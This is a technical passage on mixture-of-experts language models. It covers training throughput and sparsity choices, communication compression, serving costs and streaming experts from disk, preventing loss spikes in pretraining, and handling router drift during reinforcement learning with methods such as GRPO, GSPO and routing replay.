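Marin finished training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Training used the team's own expert-parallel software and reached 21.5 per cent model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model requires. The rest was idle or went to overheads.

The software limited each expert's capacity and dropped 3.4 per cent of assignments. Each token had eight assignments, so if the drops were independent, about a quarter of tokens would lose at least one expert in a given layer. Dial's chart of the training loss shows that the run switched partway through to a "ragged" exchange, which can send a different number of tokens to each destination instead of filling fixed slots.

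The deadline partly explains the 21.5 per cent utilisation. The team had 768 processors from mid-July and wanted a model by December, which left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week they asked whether another week of tuning would give a better model than launching at once. Taking a week of tuning from the 80 training days is worthwhile only if it raises utilisation by about a tenth, for example from 21.5 to 23.6 per cent. Dial writes that achieved utilisation influenced the design more than learning efficiency or inference speed.

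Other developers face the same problem. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* estimates that, without optimisation, communication could take more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Nvidia's newer communication library raised throughput for that model by 14 per cent over an existing specialised library. Nvidia has an interest in reporting a gain because it sells the hardware and wrote the library, but this one is modest enough to be believable.

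### Choosing sparsity for a given cluster

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, researchers at Amazon looked for the best model that a given cluster can train in a given number of days. They trained models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and extended Abnar and colleagues' law to include the size of the experts:

$$L = e + a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta} + c\, r^{-\lambda} + d\, r^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma} G^{-\eta}$$

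N and D are again total parameters and training tokens, but r is now the active share of parameters, or one minus the sparsity S. G is the width of the dense feed-forward network that the layer replaces, divided by the width of one expert. The term in c is a penalty for sparsity that a larger model or more data cannot remove. The last term is a further penalty that shrinks with finer experts and larger models.

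With active parameters fixed at 2 billion and G at 4, consider​ing the fitted constants, doubling the total from 20 billion to 40 billion parameters lowers the term in a by 0.0494 and raises the two sparsity terms by a combined 0.0258, so the predicted loss falls by 0.0236. By the usual count, the doubling adds no training compute.

Suppose both models train for the same number of days, and the smaller one processes 100 billion tokens. If the larger model takes 27 per cent longer per token, it processes only 79 billion, and the data term rises enough to cancel the larger model's advantage.

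Slowdowns of that size are realistic. The researchers timed the main operations on B200 GPUs and built a model of training speed. Its average error in predicting utilisation was under 15 per cent in each set of test runs. The model predicts that, on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design takes 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest. In a separate comparison at a sparsity of 0.958, the design with the finest experts took 2.66 times as long as the baseline.

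Finer experts are slow for two reasons. Splitting every expert in half and selecting twice as many leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but each token's vector goes to twice as many experts, which doubles the traffic. The GPU also does many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. Estimates of GPU utilisation that treat them as one large multiplication can be too high by up to a factor of ten.

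The researchers considered a case with 32 GPUs and five days. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute-only rule selects the sparsest model in its range, with S = 0.985. But the cluster can't complete that many FLOP in five days if the model's sparsity is above 0.96. The best design for the cluster has an intermediate sparsity, and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. This difference is about four times the law's typical error on held-out models, so it is probably real. The researchers also trained some of the selected designs, with up to 250 billion total parameters, and report that the ranking by hardware time reversed the ranking by FLOP, as predicted.

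The exact optimum won't apply to other clusters. Amazon's machines have eight GPUs each, with slower links between machines, whereas Open Athena had 64 GPUs on fast links. A developer with larger groups of closely linked GPUs can probably use a sparser model. The method is more useful than the number, and consists of measuring each candidate's speed on the cluster, calculating how many tokens it can process in the available days, and only then comparing predicted losses.

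### Compressing tokens before sending them

Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, estimated that communication takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic for Qwen3-235B-A22B on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. The estimate counts half a byte for each entry of a token's vector sent to an expert and two bytes for each entry sent back. However, their formula counts one matrix per expert, and Qwen3's experts have three. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to about three. Communication would still take most of the time unless the software overlapped it with other work.

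The traffic depends on the number of experts selected and the length of the vector. Selecting fewer experts would reduce the computation available to each token, so LatentMoE, a design from Nvidia, shortens the vector:

$$y = W_{\uparrow} \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(W_{\downarrow} x) + \sum_{j} E_j^{\text{shared}}(x)$$

W↓ and W↑ are the compressing and expanding matrices introduced earlier in Kimi K3's specification. The router and the shared experts still use the full vector.

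Halving the length of the compressed vector halves both the traffic and the size of each routed expert. In a model that selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, a developer can use this saving to double the number of experts to 256 without increasing their total size. If the model still selects 8, the traffic is halved. If it selects 16, the traffic returns to its original level, and each token has many more possible combinations of experts. Elango and colleagues recommend selecting 16, and report that this design was more accurate than a standard MoE at the same inference cost in models of up to 95 billion parameters. They also expect quality to collapse if the vector is shorter than some minimum length, which depends on the task.

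Kimi K3's compressed vectors have 3,584 numbers, half the full width, and each vector goes to 16 experts. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation for running the model in which each number takes about one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back. If all the selected experts are on other GPUs, one token generates about 16 MB of traffic over the 92 MoE layers, compared with 32 MB at full width. Compression requires two extra matrices in each layer, which add 4.7 billion active parameters, less than a twentieth of K3's 104 billion.

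Teams outside Kimi have adopted the compression design. Nvidia uses it in Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, and Open Athena used it to halve Marin's vectors from 6,144 numbers to 3,072. This is better evidence for compression than Kimi's report that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, because that gain also reflects changes to attention, data and training.

### Serving many users and serving one

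When a model generates text, each user contributes one token per step. A server handles many users at once and reads each expert's weights once for all the tokens that selected it. The table shows the effect for Kimi K3 if tokens choose experts evenly and independently. K3 stores each expert weight in about 4.25 bits, including scaling factors.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read per layer | Expert weights read, all layers | Weights read per token |
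|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| 16 | 224 | 362 GB | 23 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 990 GB | 15 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,432 GB | 5.6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1,446 GB | 1.4 GB |

A single user gets the full benefit of sparsity, because the GPUs read less than 2 per cent of the experts for each token. Batching a few users together reduces the reading per token only slightly. In a dense model, 16 users share one reading of the weights, which cuts the reading per token by a factor of 16. In K3, the 16 tokens mostly select different experts, so the reading per token falls by only 12 per cent. Real tokens from similar texts would share more experts, but the reduction would still be much smaller than in a dense model.

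When a model serves hundreds of users at once, nearly every expert runs at every step, and each extra token adds little time. Li and colleagues timed one K3 expert layer on 32 GPUs with artificial inputs. It took 128 microseconds with 2 tokens per GPU and 240 with 128 tokens per GPU, so 64 times as many tokens took less than twice as long.

Elango and colleagues estimate how large a batch must be before arithmetic rather than memory limits speed. For Qwen3-235B-A22B on their GPUs, they get 1,418 tokens per expert. They count one byte per value, but the 4-bit values they assume take half a byte, and correcting this lowers the threshold to about 434. Since each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, the batch must still contain about 7,000 tokens, which requires about 7,000 people generating text at once. Only a large service has that many, which is one reason a hosted MoE can be far cheaper per token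 than the same model on a private server.

### Running the model from disk

When a model serves a single user, it reads so few experts per token that most can stay on disk. The software keeps the attention and router weights in memory and fetches the selected experts as it needs them. Willison (2026) reported in March that the developer Dan Woods had run Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 48 GB of memory. Another developer ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB. The Qwen model also ran on an iPhone, at 0.6 tokens per second.

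The 48 GB laptop generated at least 4.4 tokens per second, according to *SSD Expert Streaming*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The blog WhyOps reports that the model took up 209 GB on disk and its permanently loaded parts only 5.5 GB. The operating system kept about 35 GB of recently used experts in memory, which met 71 per cent of the requests. The laptop's disk can deliver 17.5 GB per second, so reading a dense model of the same size would take about 12 seconds for every token.

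Streaming depends on a fast internal disk. Participants in the thread discussed streaming on Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer, where an external drive would supply only about 2 GB per second. Streaming also suits one user at a time, because even a moderate batch uses most of the experts.

Loading only some of the experts would be simpler, but it normally fails because the tokens within one task use different experts. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* describes EMO, a small model with 14 billion parameters, which was trained to avoid this by making all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts. With only 32 of its 128 experts, EMO lost about one percentage point on average across several benchmarks. Developers of the largest models would have to adopt the method during pretraining.

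### Who can run and inspect open models

The table below shows how many B200 GPUs it would take to hold each model in memory. The first count is for the weights at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the second is for the full training state at 16 bytes per parameter. Both leave out working memory, so the real requirements are higher.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4.25 bits | GPUs to hold the weights | GPUs to hold the training state |
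|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 1.5 TB | 8 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 0.85 TB | 5 | 129 |
| Ergo | 1.1T | 0.58 TB | 3 | 89 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535B | 0.28 TB | 2 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 0.21 TB | 2 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 0.15 TB | 1 | 23 |

A model can run on much less hardware than its developer recommends. Kimi's model card on Dell's version of the Hugging Face site lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Kimi's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them to serve the model efficiently. A university group could plausibly rent the single server, while the larger installation is realistic mainly for companies and national facilities.

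An outside evaluator who only needs answers can pay for a hosted version. Kimi costs $15 per million output tokens, so 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150. A laptop running the smaller Qwen model at 4.4 tokens per second would take 26 days to generate that much text. But a hosted service usually returns only text, so anyone who wants to see which experts the router selected has to run the model themselves.

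Recording the routes takes less hardware if the text already exists. The researcher can load one layer, run every token through it, save the results and move on to the next layer, so the machine reads each expert from disk only once, however many tokens there are. On the laptop described above, reading all 209 GB would take about 12 seconds per pass, plus the time for the arithmetic. A small team can therefore record the routes for a large collection of fixed texts, even if it can't run the model fast enough for conversation.

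Retraining the whole model takes much more memory, as the last column of the table shows. Retraining only a small part avoids most of that memory use. When Yoon and colleagues retrained a single router, for example, they needed gradients and running averages for only a tiny share of the parameters.

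## Preventing loss spikes in pretraining

A training run that fits on its cluster can still fail because of a loss spike. Training loss normally falls slowly, with small variations between batches, but in a spike it rises sharply within a few steps. It may then return to its earlier course, settle at a higher level, or diverge, meaning that it keeps rising.

*EnergyCal* (Fujitake, 2026) counts a step as a spike if its loss exceeds the median of the previous 101 steps by more than 0.5, by more than 20 per cent and by more than eight times the usual variation. If the median is 3.3 and the variation is small, the loss has to exceed 3.96. In one set of Fujitake's runs, a 4-billion-parameter MoE averaged 37 separate spikes in 10,000 steps, and the highest loss averaged 40. Guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.5, so at the worst moments the model gave the correct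 tokens almost no probability. Even so, every run recovered and finished.

### Why routing adds instability

Dense models have loss spikes too, but routing adds another cause in MoE models. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a change of 0.02 in one score can replace one expert with the other and make the layer's output jump, as the first worked example showed. Near-ties are common when the router only weakly favors some experts over others, which Li and colleagues found mostly in the early layers of their 50-billion-parameter models.

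Rounding can also change the weights. Most training arithmetic uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 2 and 4 the gaps are 1/64, but between 128 and 256 they are 1. *ST-MoE* (2022), a Google study of how to stabilise sparse models, gives the example of a softmax over ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. The highest score should get a weight of 0.142, but bfloat16 rounds that score to 128, so all eleven scores become equal and its weight falls to 0.091.

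### Router z-loss

*ST-MoE* introduced the router z-loss to keep scores small enough to avoid such errors:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left( \log \sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{s_{ij}} \right)^2$$

B is the number of tokens, E the number of experts and s_ij the score of expert j for token i. For the earlier scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -1.0, the exponentials add up to 12.12. The logarithm of that sum is 2.49, and squaring it gives a penalty of 6.2. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises the penalty to 156. The training loss includes this penalty multiplied by a small weight, 0.001 in *ST-MoE*. Clipping large scores would not have the same effect, because the scores have already been rounded by the time they are clipped.

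The researchers tested the z-loss on a model with 32 experts per layer, which they chose because about a third of its runs were unstable and it took fairly little compute to train. Four of six runs were stable without the z-loss, while all three runs with it were stable and had slightly better quality. Three runs are too few to be sure that the z-loss improved stability, because if two-thirds of runs are stable without it, three in a row will be stable about 30 per cent of the time. *OLMoE* (2024) later reported that using the same z-loss weight gave fewer spikes and lower loss but slowed training by about 2 per cent.

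Researchers still use the z-loss, though less uniformly. *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.0001, and *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses it in only some of its MoE runs. *DTop-p MoE* (2025) drops the z-loss because it made the router's preferences too flat. This can happen because the penalty pushes each score down in proportion to its softmax weight. In the example, it pushes the highest score down 20 times as hard as the lowest.

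The z-loss also does not balance the experts. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), a model trained with the z-loss alone effectively used only 28 of its 512 experts. Adding a small balancing loss raised that number to 474 and lowered the language-modelling loss from 4.163 to 4.119.

Anyone copying a z-loss weight also needs to know how the software averages the penalty. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that, with four experts per token, differences in averaging can make the penalty four times weaker or stronger than intended.

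The router z-loss seems to have become less common among the largest models. The training settings listed for DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 don't include it. One likely reason is that many routers no longer apply a softmax over all the experts. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues chose the sigmoid for Trinity Large partly because it keeps router scores more stable.

### DeepSeek-V4's recurring spikes

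DeepSeek had notable trouble with instability while training its V4 models. Engineers usually respond to a loss spike by rolling back, which means restoring a copy of the model saved before the spike and resuming training from there. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, rollbacks helped only until the spikes returned. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers (abnormally large values) in the MoE layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

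DeepSeek calls this a vicious cycle but doesn't spell out its steps. In one plausible version, an expert outputs a very large value for some token. The layer adds this value to the token's vector, which changes the router scores in later layers and sends the token to experts with little training on such vectors. Their errors produce large gradients, and the resulting update makes further outliers more likely.

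DeepSeek's first remedy, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts using parameters from some steps earlier. DeepSeek doesn't say how many, so suppose the delay is five steps:

1. At step 100, the software loads the batch that the model will train on at step 105.
2. It runs this batch through the model with the step-100 parameters and stores the numbers of the experts that the routers select.
3. Training continues as usual on the batches for steps 100 to 104, using selections stored earlier.
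4. At step 105, the model processes the stored batch with its current parameters, but each token goes to the experts selected at step 100.

Only the choice of experts is out of date, so a bad update at step 104 can still distort the vectors at step 105, but it can't also change which experts process them.

The extra run through the model would add about a third to the training arithmetic, since running a model takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per active parameter that training uses. DeepSeek kept the added time to about 20 per cent by overlapping the extra run with other work. The system also turns on anticipatory routing only when it detects a spike. It automatically rolls back a short way, uses anticipatory routing for a while and then returns to normal training. If anticipatory routing were active for 5 per cent of the steps, it would add about 1 per cent to the total time, plus the time spent repeating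 steps.

### Clamping the experts' activations

The second remedy limits the outliers directly, and DeepSeek used it throughout the training of both V4 models. Each expert multiplies two sets of intermediate values, called the gate and the linear part. Both grow with the input, so a tenfold larger input can give a hundredfold larger product. DeepSeek clamps the linear part to between -10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10. Values of 60 and 40 would both become 10, reducing their product from 2,400 to 100. The gate needs no lower limit because its activation function turns large negative inputs into values close to zero.

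Clamping keeps the multiplication for ordinary values. Removing it altogether would be simpler, but it makes the model worse. When *ST-MoE* replaced a similar gated network with an ungated one, all three runs were stable but the loss was 0.09 higher.

DeepSeek reports that both techniques helped stabilise training without harming performance, but says it has no comprehensive theoretical explanation of why they work. It does not report runs that used only one of them.

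*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports separate evidence on clamping, from a model with 196 billion total and 11 billion active parameters. Late in training, the outputs of one or two experts in some of the deepest layers grew rapidly while the typical expert's stayed level. Rescaling the experts' weights only delayed the growth, but clamping their activations stopped it. Because the training loss looked the same with either remedy or with none, the comparison shows that clamping controls outliers but not that it prevents loss spikes.

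### Runs that report no spikes

Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens and Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, both without a loss spike, according to their developers. Neither used anticipatory routing.

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active. *Kimi K2* (2025) credits the model's stability to QK-Clip, which acts on attention, not the router. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, or logit, that determines how much information passes between them. In a smaller model trained with the ordinary Muon optimiser, the largest logits soon exceeded 1,000, a level at which spikes are common. QK-Clip checks the largest logit in each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention. If that logit is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the two weight matrices that produce it. For example, if the largest logit is 400, QK-Clip halves both matrices, which divides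 the logit by four and brings it down to 100.

Trinity Large's first runs failed in a different way. The loss stopped improving as tokens concentrated on a few experts, without any spike. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, helped only for a while, as did two adjustments to the normalisation layers. With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

- the new balancing updates described earlier;
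- 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic in the main matrix multiplications;
- a small balancing loss within each sequence;
- six dense layers at the start of the model instead of three;
- a block on attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence;
- a z-loss, apparently on the model's output scores and not the router's.

The last change had no effect at first because a bug set its weight to zero. The team introduced it partway through the run, at a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilised the network, so it can't explain why the run was stable before then. The other five changes remain candidates, and Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test them separately.

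Kimi's report has a similar gap, because there was no full-size run without QK-Clip for comparison. The two models also differ in size, data, attention and routing, so comparing them can't show which method works better. Both used Muon and some method of limiting attention logits, but given their other differences, this could be a coincidence.

### What a controlled test would vary

A good test of DeepSeek's two remedies would train four versions of one model: with neither remedy, with each alone and with both. All four should share the same data order, learning rate and set of random starting points, and the researchers should define a spike in advance. The model must be large enough to spike regularly. If a third of ordinary runs fail, a remedy needs eight stable runs in a row to make chance an unlikely explanation, since a remedy with no effect would produce that streak about 4 per cent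 of the time. Counting spikes within each run gives more information from fewer runs.

DeepSeek's automatic response also combines anticipatory routing with a rollback, so the test should compare it with a rollback alone from the same checkpoint. In early experiments for Step 3.5 Flash, restarting from a nearby checkpoint was often enough to avoid a spike. The developers suspected rare rounding errors in Muon's bfloat16 calculations. The spikes did not return after they switched those calculations to float16, a more precise 16-bit format.

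Fujitake's experiments come closest to such a test, though they concern another remedy, EnergyCal, which shrinks the updates to an expert when the output of Muon's main calculation for that expert is unusually small. With the learning rate unchanged and three starting points per version, EnergyCal cut the total height of the spikes by about 96 per cent. The cause is still unsettled, because Fujitake did not test whether shrinking all the experts' updates equally would work as well, and changing single updates failed to prevent the two spikes he examined that way. The models also trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, about a 25,000th of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data.

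### What to log and when to intervene

The loss alone gives little warning, so developers need to record measurements from inside the model, layer by layer where possible.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expert output relative to the median | Rises while the median stays level | Outliers in a few experts |
| Smallest expert activation relative to the median | Falls towards zero | Experts that no longer contribute |
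| Largest attention logit | Keeps growing beyond about 100 | Unstable attention |
| Largest router score | Keeps growing | Rounding errors in routing |
| MaxVio | Climbs suddenly after a stable period | Routing collapse |
| Highest loss in any part of the batch, minus the average | Jumps | Unusual or badly mixed data |

On the 4,096 GPUs that trained Step 3.5 Flash, such logging produced nearly 6 million messages per training step. Collecting them during the step would have taken several seconds, but sending them to a separate server cut the delay to about a tenth of a second.

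Developers should clamp expert activations, limit attention logits and compute the router's exponentials in 32-bit arithmetic from the start, since these protections add the least overhead. They should also save checkpoints often and record which data went into each batch.

After a spike, the first step is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint and replay the same batches with nothing changed. If the spike doesn't recur, the most likely cause is a numerical or hardware fault, and the precision of the optimiser's calculations is worth checking. If it does recur, replaying from the same checkpoint with different batches shows whether the data caused it.

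If the data isn't the cause, the team can use the first measurement that moved as a guide to what to change. QK-Clip or a similar method can limit growing attention logits, and tighter clamping can limit growing expert outputs. If spikes keep returning along with outliers in the MoE layers, anticipatory routing is worth its temporary 20 per cent overhead. Lowering the learning rate for the rest of the run should come later, since it slows learning and only postponed Trinity's problem. When time allows, the team should test each change separately from the same saved copy to find out which one to keep.

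## Keeping reinforcement learning stable when routes change

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at solving problems. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers. In an MoE model, a token may go through one set of experts when the model writes an answer and a different set when training processes it. Training can then adjust experts that weren't used to produce the answer, and the run may slow down or collapse.

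### The training loop and the probability ratio

Reinforcement learning usually uses two separate systems. A generating system, such as vLLM or SGLang, writes the answers. A training system, such as Megatron, runs those answers through its own copy of the model to get the probability of every token, then updates the parameters and sends them back to the generating system.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, and rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have an advantage of -0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

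Generating long answers is slow, so developers often split a large batch of them into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the second mini-batch, the model already differs from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, and both probabilities depend on the question and the earlier tokens. For an answer with advantage A, GRPO tries to increase

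$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.27)\, A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The limits vary, but these are common.

A single changed expert can push a ratio past these limits. In the earlier four-expert example, the layer combined A's output of (2, 0) with B's output of (0, 4) to get (1.46, 1.08). Suppose these are the scores of two possible next tokens, X and Y. A softmax gives X a probability of 0.595. An update then raises expert C's router score from 0.99 to 1.01, so C replaces B. If C produces (1, 0), the scores become (1.73, 0) and X's probability rises to 0.849. The ratio is 1.43, which exceeds the limit of 1.27. A rise of the same size in C's score, from 0.97 to 0.99, would have left the ratio at exactly 1.

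If the answer was right, the objective is flat above 1.27, so X contributes no gradient. If the answer was wrong, clipping sets no upper limit, so X counts 1.43 times as much as it should. A changed expert that makes a token in a wrong answer ten times as likely also multiplies that token's weight by ten.

### Two causes of router drift

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the full ratio into two factors:

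$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The generating system gives the token probability μ_old, and the training system, using the same parameters, gives it π_old. The first factor therefore measures numerical differences between the two systems, while the second measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. Router drift can enlarge either factor.

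The numerical differences come from rounding. In bfloat16, adding 0.5 to 128 twice gives 128, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.5s together first gives 129. The two systems add numbers in different orders, and even one system may change its order when the number of requests changes. In a dense model, such errors usually change the output only slightly. In an MoE model, they can also change which of two nearly tied experts runs.

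Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between the inference and training engines. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and selects eight experts in each. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, then ran the same tokens through Megatron, the training engine, without updating the model. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

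*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the base version of the same model, each update changed roughly 10 per cent of the experts selected for the same answer.

The two figures are similar but measure different things. Ma and colleagues count a routing decision as different if even one of its eight experts changes. If only one expert changed in most of these decisions, numerical differences changed just over 1 per cent of the selected experts. A single update would then cause several times as much drift as the numerical differences between the systems. Developers can reduce the effect of updates by making fewer per batch, but the numerical differences remain even with one update per batch.

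### Measuring the ratio over a whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here y is the answer and |y| is its length in tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.43 and the others stay at 1, s is 1.00036. Changing experts raises some token probabilities and lowers others, so many of the effects cancel out in the mean.

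The limits have to be much tighter because s varies so little. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. The answer in the example is just inside the upper limit, but a second token with the same ratio would push it past that limit, and GSPO would clip the entire answer. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with it learned faster for the same compute. It also converged normally without routing replay, described below, which GRPO needed.

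GSPO's benefit probably comes from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but did not weight answers by s. The learning curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly overlapped. This may be because s is usually so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little.

### Recording the routes and replaying them

Routing replay keeps the token ratios and instead holds the choice of experts fixed. The original version records the experts that the training system selects with the old parameters, then reuses them during the updates. This removes the routing drift caused by updates, but not the routing differences between the training and inference systems. It has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

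Ma and colleagues' version, rollout routing replay (R3), records which experts the generating system selects while writing the answer. The training system uses those experts whenever it processes the answer, which deals with both causes. In the example, it would keep A and B even after C overtook B, and X's ratio would stay at 1. The training system calculates the recorded experts' output weights from its own current scores, so the router can still learn how to weight A and B.

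Replay removed most of the extra mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the two systems' probabilities, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. Replay reduced it from 0.00154 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense 8-billion-parameter model.

They then trained the model on mathematics for up to 180 steps. For each method, the table gives the model's highest average score across four benchmarks at any one step. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio between the two systems' probabilities, capped at 2. A dash marks an omitted combination.

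| Method | Fine-tuned model, 8 updates per batch | Fine-tuned model, 1 update | Base model, 1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 (collapsed at step 120) | 62.2 (collapsed at step 60) | 61.7 (collapsed at step 105) |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – | – |
| GRPO + TIS | – | 66.2 (collapsed at step 105) | 69.2 |
| GRPO + R3 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GRPO + TIS + R3 | – | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| GSPO + R3 | 69.0 | – | – |

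The collapses are stronger evidence than the scores, since differences of a point or two between stable runs could be due to chance. GRPO with R3 never collapsed, while GRPO without replay collapsed in all five settings, including a software engineering test and a test with a different model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

R3 adds little overhead. Each token needs 48 × 8 = 384 expert numbers at one byte each, so the routes of a 30,000-token answer take up about 12 MB. Recording and replaying the routes slowed training by about 3 per cent.

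### Predicting the next routes

Recorded routes go out of date as the router changes. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces predictive routing replay, which tries to record the routes the router will choose after the next few updates. In each layer, a small matrix called the predictor adds a correction to the router's scores before the model selects its experts. If expert C's score is 0.99 and has been rising, a correction of 0.02 puts it ahead of expert B straight away. The training system then replays this predicted selection.

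The predictor starts at zero, so at first the method is ordinary replay. During the updates, training adjusts the predictor to reduce the KL divergence between the predicted router probabilities and the current ones. The adjusted predictor takes effect when the model next records routes.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Dong and colleagues report 40.3 per cent for GRPO with predictive replay, 28.0 per cent for replay without prediction and 30.9 per cent for GSPO. The gains are large, but all three scores are low for this model. Ma and colleagues reached 60.9 per cent on the same benchmark using R3 with the same base model. Their training settings differed, so this doesn't show that R3 is better, but prediction may help less in a stronger training setup.

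### Filtering out answers with high drift

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, leave the training system's routes alone and discard the answers whose routes have changed most. For each layer, they calculate the share of an answer's expert selections that went to each expert, once in the generating system and once in the training system. The drift score is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, averaged over the layers:

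$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e} \left|u_{l,e}^{\text{gen}} - u_{l,e}^{\text{train}}\right|$$

L is the number of MoE layers and u_{l,e} is the share for expert e in layer l. If four experts have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 during generation and 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 during training, that layer's drift is 0.05.

Router Drift Control (RDC) ranks answers of similar length by this score and discards the highest-scoring 8 per cent before each update. The score can miss drift because it uses totals for the whole answer. If one token moves from expert A to B and another moves from B to A, the shares don't change and the score is zero.

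The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B and combined RDC with TIS. The table shows the average of the best accuracies on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In asynchronous training, generation and updates run at the same time, so the model often trains on answers generated by older versions of itself.

| Training | GRPO | GRPO + R3 | GRPO + TIS | GRPO + TIS + RDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
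| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the filter. The filter made almost no difference with one update per batch, but added more than five points when the answers were older. Jin and colleagues did not test discarding 8 per cent of answers at random, so some of the gain might come from using fewer answers.

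### Whether replay trains the wrong experts

Jin and colleagues object that replay trains the model on routes that its current router would not choose. In the running example, C now processes tokens like X, but replay sends the training signal to B, so neither C's parameters nor its router score get a gradient from this token. The calculated gradient therefore differs from the gradient for the model using its current routes.

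Ma and colleagues see the same substitution as an advantage. B helped produce the rewarded answer and C did not, so adjusting C based on that reward adds noise. Both arguments are sound, because replay gives a steadier gradient than the router's own choices would, but for a slightly different model. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who also work on the Qwen team, acknowledge this bias and say that theory alone cannot settle whether it outweighs the benefit.

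Dong and colleagues prove that the bias in the gradient is at most proportional to the difference between the replayed and current routes. Since the model records new routes with each new batch of answers, the bias should be small when training uses each batch for only a few updates. It can grow after many updates, or when the answers come from much older versions of the model.

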